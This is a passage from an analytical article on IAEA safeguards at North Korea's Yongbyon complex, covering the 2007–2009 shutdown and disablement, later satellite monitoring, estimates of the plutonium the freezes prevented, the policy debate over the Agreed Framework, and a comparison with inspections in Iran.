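| 9 April | 109 | Security Council meets but issues no statement |
| 30 June | 191 | Reprocessing ends, by North Korea's account |
| 8 January 2004 | 383 | Hecker sees the empty pond |

Inspectors reported the interference at the pond on the day it happened, about 90 days inside the IAEA's three-month detection goal for spent fuel.

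The agency also assumed that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into bomb parts. North Korea took six months to process the whole stock, but it needed only about a third of the rods for one significant quantity (8 kg) of plutonium. If it started in mid-January and worked at a steady pace, it would have separated that amount in about 53 days, by 9 March, which was day 78 and a month before the Security Council met. The agency estimated that a state could turn already separated plutonium into bomb parts in three weeks at most, and it no longer had any inspectors in the country.

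## 2007 to 2026: a second monitored shutdown and the dispute over how long a freeze can last

North Korea ran the 5 MWe reactor for most of the next four and a half years, reportedly reprocessed another load of its fuel in 2005, and announced its first nuclear test in October 2006. In July 2007 it shut the Yongbyon plants again and let IAEA inspectors return. This shutdown lasted 21 months, about a fifth as long as the Agreed Framework freeze, but this time North Korea also took some of the equipment apart.

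### The shutdown of July 2007

The new deal came out of the Six-Party Talks, which the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia had begun in August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down and seal Yongbyon as a first step. The other countries promised aid worth up to a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil, equal to two years' supply under the Agreed Framework.

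An IAEA team reached Yongbyon on 14 July 2007, and three days later the agency confirmed that the five plants from the 1994 freeze were shut. Oneindia (2007) reported that the cameras were still where inspectors had left them in 2002, but that they were out of date and the agency planned to replace them. The agency expected the work to cost 1.7 million euros in 2007 and 2.2 million in 2008.

The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2007) describes what inspectors did at each plant. At the reactor they installed seals, cameras and radiation monitors to cover the core, some damaged rods and the routes by which spent fuel could leave. A camera can record a flask crossing a hall, and a radiation monitor helps show whether the flask holds spent fuel. Inspectors used the same mix of devices at the Radiochemical Laboratory. At the two unfinished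 reactors they again relied on photographs and periodic visits.

Since 2002, North Korea had equipped the laboratory with machinery to strip the metal cladding off fuel rods, new columns to extract uranium and plutonium, and a line to turn plutonium oxide into metal. Officials said further work on the metal took place elsewhere. They also said they had solidified some of the waste and moved it to another building, which inspectors visited. That waste may have included some of the liquid the IAEA had wanted to measure in the 1990s.

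Inspectors had better access inside the three plants than during the Agreed Framework freeze. North Korea now let them go anywhere in the plants that their monitoring required, whereas it had previously decided case by case whether they could enter support buildings. But the arrangement did not cover material accountancy, and inspectors never saw the plutonium that North Korea had already separated. They also had no access to the IRT research reactor and the small experimental assemblies, which they had inspected until December 2002.

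The legal basis was weaker too. ElBaradei had asked the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty whether North Korea was still one of them, and they had not answered. If it was, the IAEA was entitled to inspect all its nuclear material; if not, only a 1977 agreement covering the research reactor applied. The agency got around this uncertainty with an ad hoc arrangement limited to the shutdown.

### Taking the plants partly apart

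In October 2007 North Korea agreed to go further and "disable" the plants, which meant making them slow to restart without destroying them. Work began in November with American technicians on site. The IAEA watched and took photographs, but the six governments had not asked it to take part. At the fuel plant and the laboratory, workers removed and stored key equipment. At the reactor they began unloading the fuel, and in June 2008 North Korea demolished the cooling tower.

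Hecker visited in February 2008, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008) includes his findings. By North Korea's count, it had finished 10 of 12 disabling steps. It still had to unload the reactor and either sell its fresh fuel or make it unusable. Hecker thought a restart would take 6 to 18 months, depending on how far the disabling went. The reactor could then make about 6 kg of plutonium a year again. He concluded that North Korea's leaders had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other countries kept their promises, but had kept the means to restart in case those countries did not.

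By then North Korea was deliberately slowing the disablement. Its officials said only 200,000 tonnes of oil had arrived and they were "adjusting the speed of disablement to the speed of the five parties". The Senate staff member who travelled with Hecker agreed that deliveries were late. The State Department said the suppliers had tried to keep to 50,000 tonnes a month. North Korea had also missed a deadline of 31 December 2007 for declaring its nuclear programmes.

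By August 2008 more than half the rods were out of the core. Inspectors had measured them and kept them under surveillance in the pond, according to the IAEA's *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea (RPDC)* (2008). On 18 August North Korea told the agency that it had suspended work to disable the reactor.

### The operating records

On 8 May 2008 North Korea gave 18,822 pages of records to Sung Kim, the head of the State Department's Korea desk, who told reporters that they appeared to be a complete set, according to The Washington Times (2008). The IAEA had tried for years to put this kind of evidence under seal. The State Department said the records went back to 1986 and should cover the reactor and all three reprocessing campaigns. The Arms Control Association reported that they included daily logs, production notes and receipts.

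The records did not cover the pilot plant that had made the reactor's first fuel. North Korea had told the IAEA that it destroyed that plant's operating records in 1991, before its safeguards agreement took effect (IAEA, *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée*, 2011).

North Korea said it had separated 30 kg of plutonium in all, while Hecker had estimated 40 to 50 kg. North Korea's figure is plausible. The rods reprocessed in 2003 held an estimated 25 to 30 kg, and about 26 months of operation up to the spring of 2005 would have added about 12 kg. Subtracting reprocessing losses of 10 to 30 per cent leaves 26 to 38 kg. But North Korea could have declared a plausible total and still concealed enough plutonium for two or three bombs, so the American government wanted physical evidence.

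The best source was probably the reactor's graphite, which stays in place while the fuel comes and goes. Graphite contains traces of boron, and one boron isotope absorbs neutrons far more readily than the other. The ratio of the two therefore changes as the reactor runs, and analysts can use it to estimate how many neutrons have passed through each part of the core. Adding up the results gives the plutonium the reactor has made over its life. Subtracting what is still in the fuel gives the amount available for separation, without relying on logbooks.

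### The failed verification protocol

North Korea submitted its declaration of nuclear programmes in June 2008. The United States then wanted a written protocol for verifying the declaration, including sampling and access to sites beyond the known plants, before it would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea replied that it had already earned its removal.

The dispute soon disrupted the inspections. At North Korea's request, inspectors removed their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, finishing on 24 September 2008, the IAEA (2008) announced that day. On 9 October North Korea barred them from the other plants at Yongbyon as well. President Bush removed the country from the terrorism list on 11 October, and inspectors regained access to the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant on 13 October. They could also put the seals and cameras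 back in the reprocessing plant, according to the IAEA (2008).

American officials said that North Korea had agreed to sampling in return. In November North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, a review of documents and interviews with technicians. The six governments met in Beijing in December but failed to agree on a text. Without samples, nobody could test the records against the graphite. The refusal does not prove that the declaration was false, because North Korea had been refusing samples since the early 1990s and sought concessions for each new check.

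### The expulsion of April 2009

North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009, saying it was putting a satellite into orbit. The Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA and told inspectors to remove their equipment and leave. The inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras the next day. RIA Novosti's *IAEA inspectors start leaving North Korea* (2009) reported that four inspectors set out for the airport on 16 April.

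| | Agreed Framework freeze | 2007 shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA confirmed the plants shut | November 1994 | 17 July 2007 |
| Monitoring ended | December 2002 | 15 April 2009 |
| Length | 8 years and 1 month | 21 months |
| Changes to the plants | None beyond the halt | Equipment removed, cooling tower demolished |
| Inspections outside the frozen plants | Research reactor and other declared sites | Fuel rod store only |
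| Plutonium accountancy | North Korea refused it | Not part of the arrangement |
| Removal of seals | North Korea cut them | Inspectors removed them on demand |
| Notice before removal began | 9 days | 1 day |
| Reprocessing, by North Korea's account | Began about 25 days after the first cut seal | Had begun within 10 days of the last seal's removal |

Hecker estimated that the spent fuel at Yongbyon contained about 12 kg of plutonium. He suggested letting North Korea reprocess the fuel under IAEA supervision and then shipping the plutonium abroad, since 12 kg of metal is much easier to ship than 50 tonnes of highly radioactive rods. The fuel was neither reprocessed under supervision nor shipped abroad, so it was still at Yongbyon when the inspectors left. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the fuel by the end of August 2009.

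Disabling the laboratory evidently caused very little delay. North Korea may have been able to restart it quickly because it had already prepared to do so in the autumn of 2008. The reactor stayed off until August 2013, but North Korea did not announce that it would restart it until that April. Engineers modified the cooling system instead of rebuilding the cooling tower. Most of the four-year gap was therefore probably North Korea's choice.

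### What satellites have shown since 2009

Since the expulsion the IAEA has watched North Korea through commercial satellite images and open sources, such as photographs in the state media.

This works fairly well for the reactor, which discharges warm cooling water when it runs. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) lists operating periods from August 2013 to October 2015, December 2015 to December 2018, and July 2021 onwards.

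Detecting reprocessing requires more inference. The agency looks for chemical deliveries and for smoke or steam from the plant that heats the laboratory, then compares how long the activity lasts with the time needed to process a full core. North Korea's reprocessing campaigns in 2003, 2005 and 2009 took four to five months each. The agency saw activity of similar length in 2016 and 2021, and judged it consistent with reprocessing. In 2018 the steam plant ran too briefly for a full core, which suggested maintenance or waste treatment.

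None of this measures plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives 4 to 6 kg of plutonium as a reasonable estimate for a 2025 campaign, but it bases that range on the reactor's age and size. The IAEA also does not know where North Korea got the fuel for recent operation. Inspectors counted the remaining fresh rods in 2009 and found too few to fill the reactor three times. North Korea must have made more, at a plant that could not carry out the complete process when the inspectors left.

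Enrichment is the weak point, as the centrifuge hall Hecker saw in 2010 had already shown. The IAEA's annual report of 28 August 2026 identifies a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The agency matched satellite images of a new two-storey building with photographs from Kim Jong Un's June visit that showed centrifuges on both floors. It estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). It also found signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January.

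The 2010 hall had six cascades and could make up to 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. If the new cascades are of the same size and type, 28 of them could make nearly 190 kg a year. This is a rough upper estimate because it assumes that North Korea fills the building and uses all of it for weapons. The agency could estimate the number of cascades because North Korea published the pictures. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that a further extension at Yongbyon, under construction since mid-September, was complete on the outside by late October.

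Satellite imagery has been more conclusive about the two larger reactors, because building one takes years in the open. North Korea never resumed work on either. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reported that North Korea was dismantling the 50 MWe reactor.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The usual estimate starts with the small reactor. At 5.4 kg of plutonium a year, it would have made about 43 kg in the eight years of the Agreed Framework freeze, enough for eight bombs at 5 kg each.

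That assumes 300 days of operation a year at 20 megawatts of heat, and the reactor's record supports both lower and slightly higher figures. In its first eight years it produced the 25 kg in the 1994 fuel, or 31 to 34 kg if North Korea had secretly removed another 6 to 9 kg in 1989. The rate later rose to nearly 6 kg a year, if the load that ran from June 2005 to July 2007 contained 12 kg, as Hecker thought. At these rates, eight more years would have yielded between 25 and 46 kg.

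The larger reactors would have produced far more plutonium. On the same assumptions, a reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat would make 54 kg a year, and one producing 800 megawatts would make 216 kg. The totals to the end of 2002 depend heavily on whether North Korea would have finished these reactors in 1995 and 1996, as American officials had expected.

| Assumptions | 5 MWe | 50 MWe | 200 MWe | Total |
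|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reactors finished on time, 300 days a year | 43 kg | 378 kg | 1,296 kg | About 1,700 kg |
| Both three years late, running 60 per cent of the time | 32 kg | 158 kg | 473 kg | About 660 kg |
| 50 MWe five years late, 200 MWe never finished, 60 per cent | 32 kg | 79 kg | 0 | About 110 kg |
| Neither finished, small reactor as in its first eight years | 25 kg | 0 | 0 | 25 kg |

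There are good reasons to doubt the top row. North Korea said in the 1990s that it had made only half the graphite for the 50 MWe reactor and none for the 200 MWe one. Its economy was collapsing, and by the mid-1990s it had a famine. In 2010 it showed visitors a small light-water reactor under construction, and in 2022 the IAEA still had no sign that it was operating. But that reactor was a new design, while the larger graphite reactors were scaled-up versions of one that worked. North Korea also told Hecker that the 50 MWe reactor had been within a year of completion.

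Reprocessing capacity would have been another limit. The laboratory's engineers said it could handle up to 375 kg of uranium a day, or about 112 tonnes in a 300-day operating year. Fuel at North Korea's usual irradiation holds nearly 0.6 kg of plutonium per tonne, so the laboratory could have separated about 66 kg of plutonium a year. The three reactors together would have made about 275 kg a year. Even if the unfinished second process line had doubled the laboratory's capacity, more than half the plutonium would have stayed in the fuel rods until North Korea built another plant.

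By a reasonable estimate, the 1994 to 2002 freeze prevented the production of at least 25 kg of plutonium and probably more than 100 kg, since the total would have passed 100 kg if the 50 MWe reactor had started by about 2001. The freeze also delayed North Korea's use of the 25 kg already in the 1994 fuel by about eight years. The 2007 shutdown prevented much less, about 9 kg over 21 months.

### Eight years gained or a reversible pause

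Gallucci, Hecker and Joel Wit, a former State Department official who worked on the Agreed Framework, think the freeze was a good deal and that the Bush administration was wrong to abandon it. Hecker makes the case at length in *Hinge Points* (2023), written with Elliot Serbin. He treats October 2002 as the first of several moments when Washington could have contained the programme but passed up the chance without weighing the technical consequences. In *Fallout* (2025), Wit argues that later presidents also missed chances.

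Their best argument is that the plutonium under seal was a more urgent danger than an enrichment programme still in its early stages. The United States could have confronted North Korea over uranium while continuing the oil shipments that kept the plutonium frozen. After the shipments stopped, North Korea separated the plutonium within about seven months. The IAEA had no independent evidence of which nuclear material was used in the 2006 and 2009 tests, but thought plutonium would be consistent with what it knew of North Korea's abilities.

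John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, drew the opposite conclusion. In his memoir *Surrender Is Not an Option* (2007), he called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the Agreed Framework. Bolton and other critics argue that North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons. They say the United States paid it to pause one programme while it started another, and left it with the rods, laboratory and trained staff to resume the first whenever it liked.

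Later evidence has strengthened the charge of cheating. The IAEA traced a large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride that Libya received in February 2001, and judged that the gas very likely came from North Korea. If so, North Korea had an undeclared plant for making the gas before 2001, while inspectors were living at Yongbyon. This is stronger evidence of cheating than attempted purchases, but it does not show that North Korea was already enriching uranium.

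Defenders of the agreement can accept all this and still ask what its critics gained by ending it. North Korea kept its uranium programme and got the plutonium as well. Bolton's side could answer that continuing the oil shipments would have rewarded the violation and encouraged other governments to cheat. Those are real drawbacks, but they have to be weighed against several bombs' worth of plutonium, and the administration had no plan for keeping the fuel rods in the pond.

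The defenders' claim is weaker when they suggest that the freeze could have lasted indefinitely. By late 2002 there was no longer time to check North Korea's past plutonium production before KEDO's first key components were due. Even without a dispute about uranium, the two sides would have had to delay the reactors again or waive the checks. The decisions of late 2002 probably ended the freeze a few years early, and those years could have been valuable, but the agreement's schedule was already leading to a crisis.

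Whether the price was fair depends mostly on whether the freeze kept the unfinished reactors from operating. The fuel oil and monitoring cost about $72 million in 1996. If the freeze stopped only the small reactor, that was roughly $13 million per kilogram of plutonium prevented. If it also stopped a working 50 MWe reactor, the cost falls to about $1.2 million per kilogram. Bolton's description of the freeze as a reversible pause fits the small reactor and the spent fuel well, but not the larger reactors, which Hecker judged beyond saving by 2008.

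### Why the freezes ended when they did

With only two shutdowns in one country, it is hard to separate the causes, but some explanations fit the dates better than others.

Keeping the plants and fuel intact made it easy for North Korea to abandon both agreements, but does not explain the timing, because it could have restarted the reactor in 1998 as well as in 2002. Disabling the equipment did not make the 2007 shutdown last longer. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, recommends starting with a freeze on making bomb material, then gradually disabling and dismantling the plants. The 2007 deal followed that order but collapsed before the dismantling stage, with the fuel still in the country. The state of the plants mainly determined what remained when each freeze ended.

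The connection between late benefits and North Korea's behaviour is clearer. North Korea slowed the disabling work in early 2008 when oil was late, and stopped it in August when the United States did not remove the country from the terrorism list. It readmitted inspectors two days after the removal. Under the Agreed Framework, however, it tolerated years of delay in the reactor project without breaking the freeze, and announced the end of the freeze four weeks after KEDO suspended oil deliveries. North Korea seems to have slowed its cooperation when benefits were delayed and stopped cooperating when they were withheld completely. The 2009 expulsion of inspectors does not fit this pattern, because it followed a rebuke over a rocket launch.

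Suspicions about unmonitored sites caused the crisis of 2002, but they did not have to end the freeze. The United States had been just as alarmed about Kumchang-ri in 1998, and the freeze survived because North Korea eventually let Americans into the tunnels, which were empty. In 2002 the United States had no particular building to visit, so North Korea could not have cleared itself as easily. Seals at Yongbyon could not settle that dispute or a similar one in 2008, when the two governments could not agree on samples or on access beyond the declared plants.

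The 1994 freeze continued for 23 months under George W. Bush, whose administration was more hostile to the Agreed Framework than Clinton's. Many of the agreement's defenders blame that change of government for its collapse, but in 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors within three months of the inauguration of Barack Obama, who had campaigned on talking to adversaries. North Korean politics may have mattered more in 2009. Kim Jong Il reportedly had a stroke in August 2008, the month the disabling work stopped, and a government preparing for a succession may have wanted a rocket launch and a nuclear test more than oil. There is little direct evidence of what its leaders were thinking.

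Critics most often blame weak penalties. North Korea faced almost no consequences for expelling the inspectors in 2002, since the Security Council did not even issue a statement, and that may have made it readier to expel them again. But when it did so in 2009, it had been under UN sanctions for more than two years because of its 2006 test, and the Council had already criticised it for a rocket launch. Stronger penalties might have deterred it from cutting seals in 2002, but the penalties for the 2009 launch, which the IAEA's arrangement did not cover, gave it a reason to retaliate against the inspectors.

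### The Iranian comparison

Iran has also removed IAEA equipment in a dispute with other governments, although it had kept enriching uranium and never shut down all its plants. Under a 2015 agreement, it accepted extra monitoring and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran allowed the extra monitoring until February 2021, then withheld the cameras' recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

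Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants because its ordinary safeguards agreement required access regardless of what happened to the 2015 deal. The missing cameras had covered work such as making centrifuge parts, so the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing but could still measure its declared uranium. North Korea had never accepted that its safeguards obligations were separate from the Agreed Framework. It treated its safeguards agreement as suspended at the frozen plants, so inspectors lost all their monitoring there when the Framework collapsed.

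Iran's ordinary inspections broke down only after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The IAEA (2026) reported that inspectors stopped all verification on the ground in February 2026. A longer war began around the end of that month. *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that three months into the war, the agency's assessment of the nuclear programme had changed little.

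Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for nearly a year, according to a text before the agency's board (IAEA, 2026). The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within one month. At Yongbyon in 2002, governments knew within a day that the fuel was no longer under seal, but did nothing effective to stop North Korea reprocessing it. Two governments used force in Iran, and a year later inspectors still could not account for the uranium.
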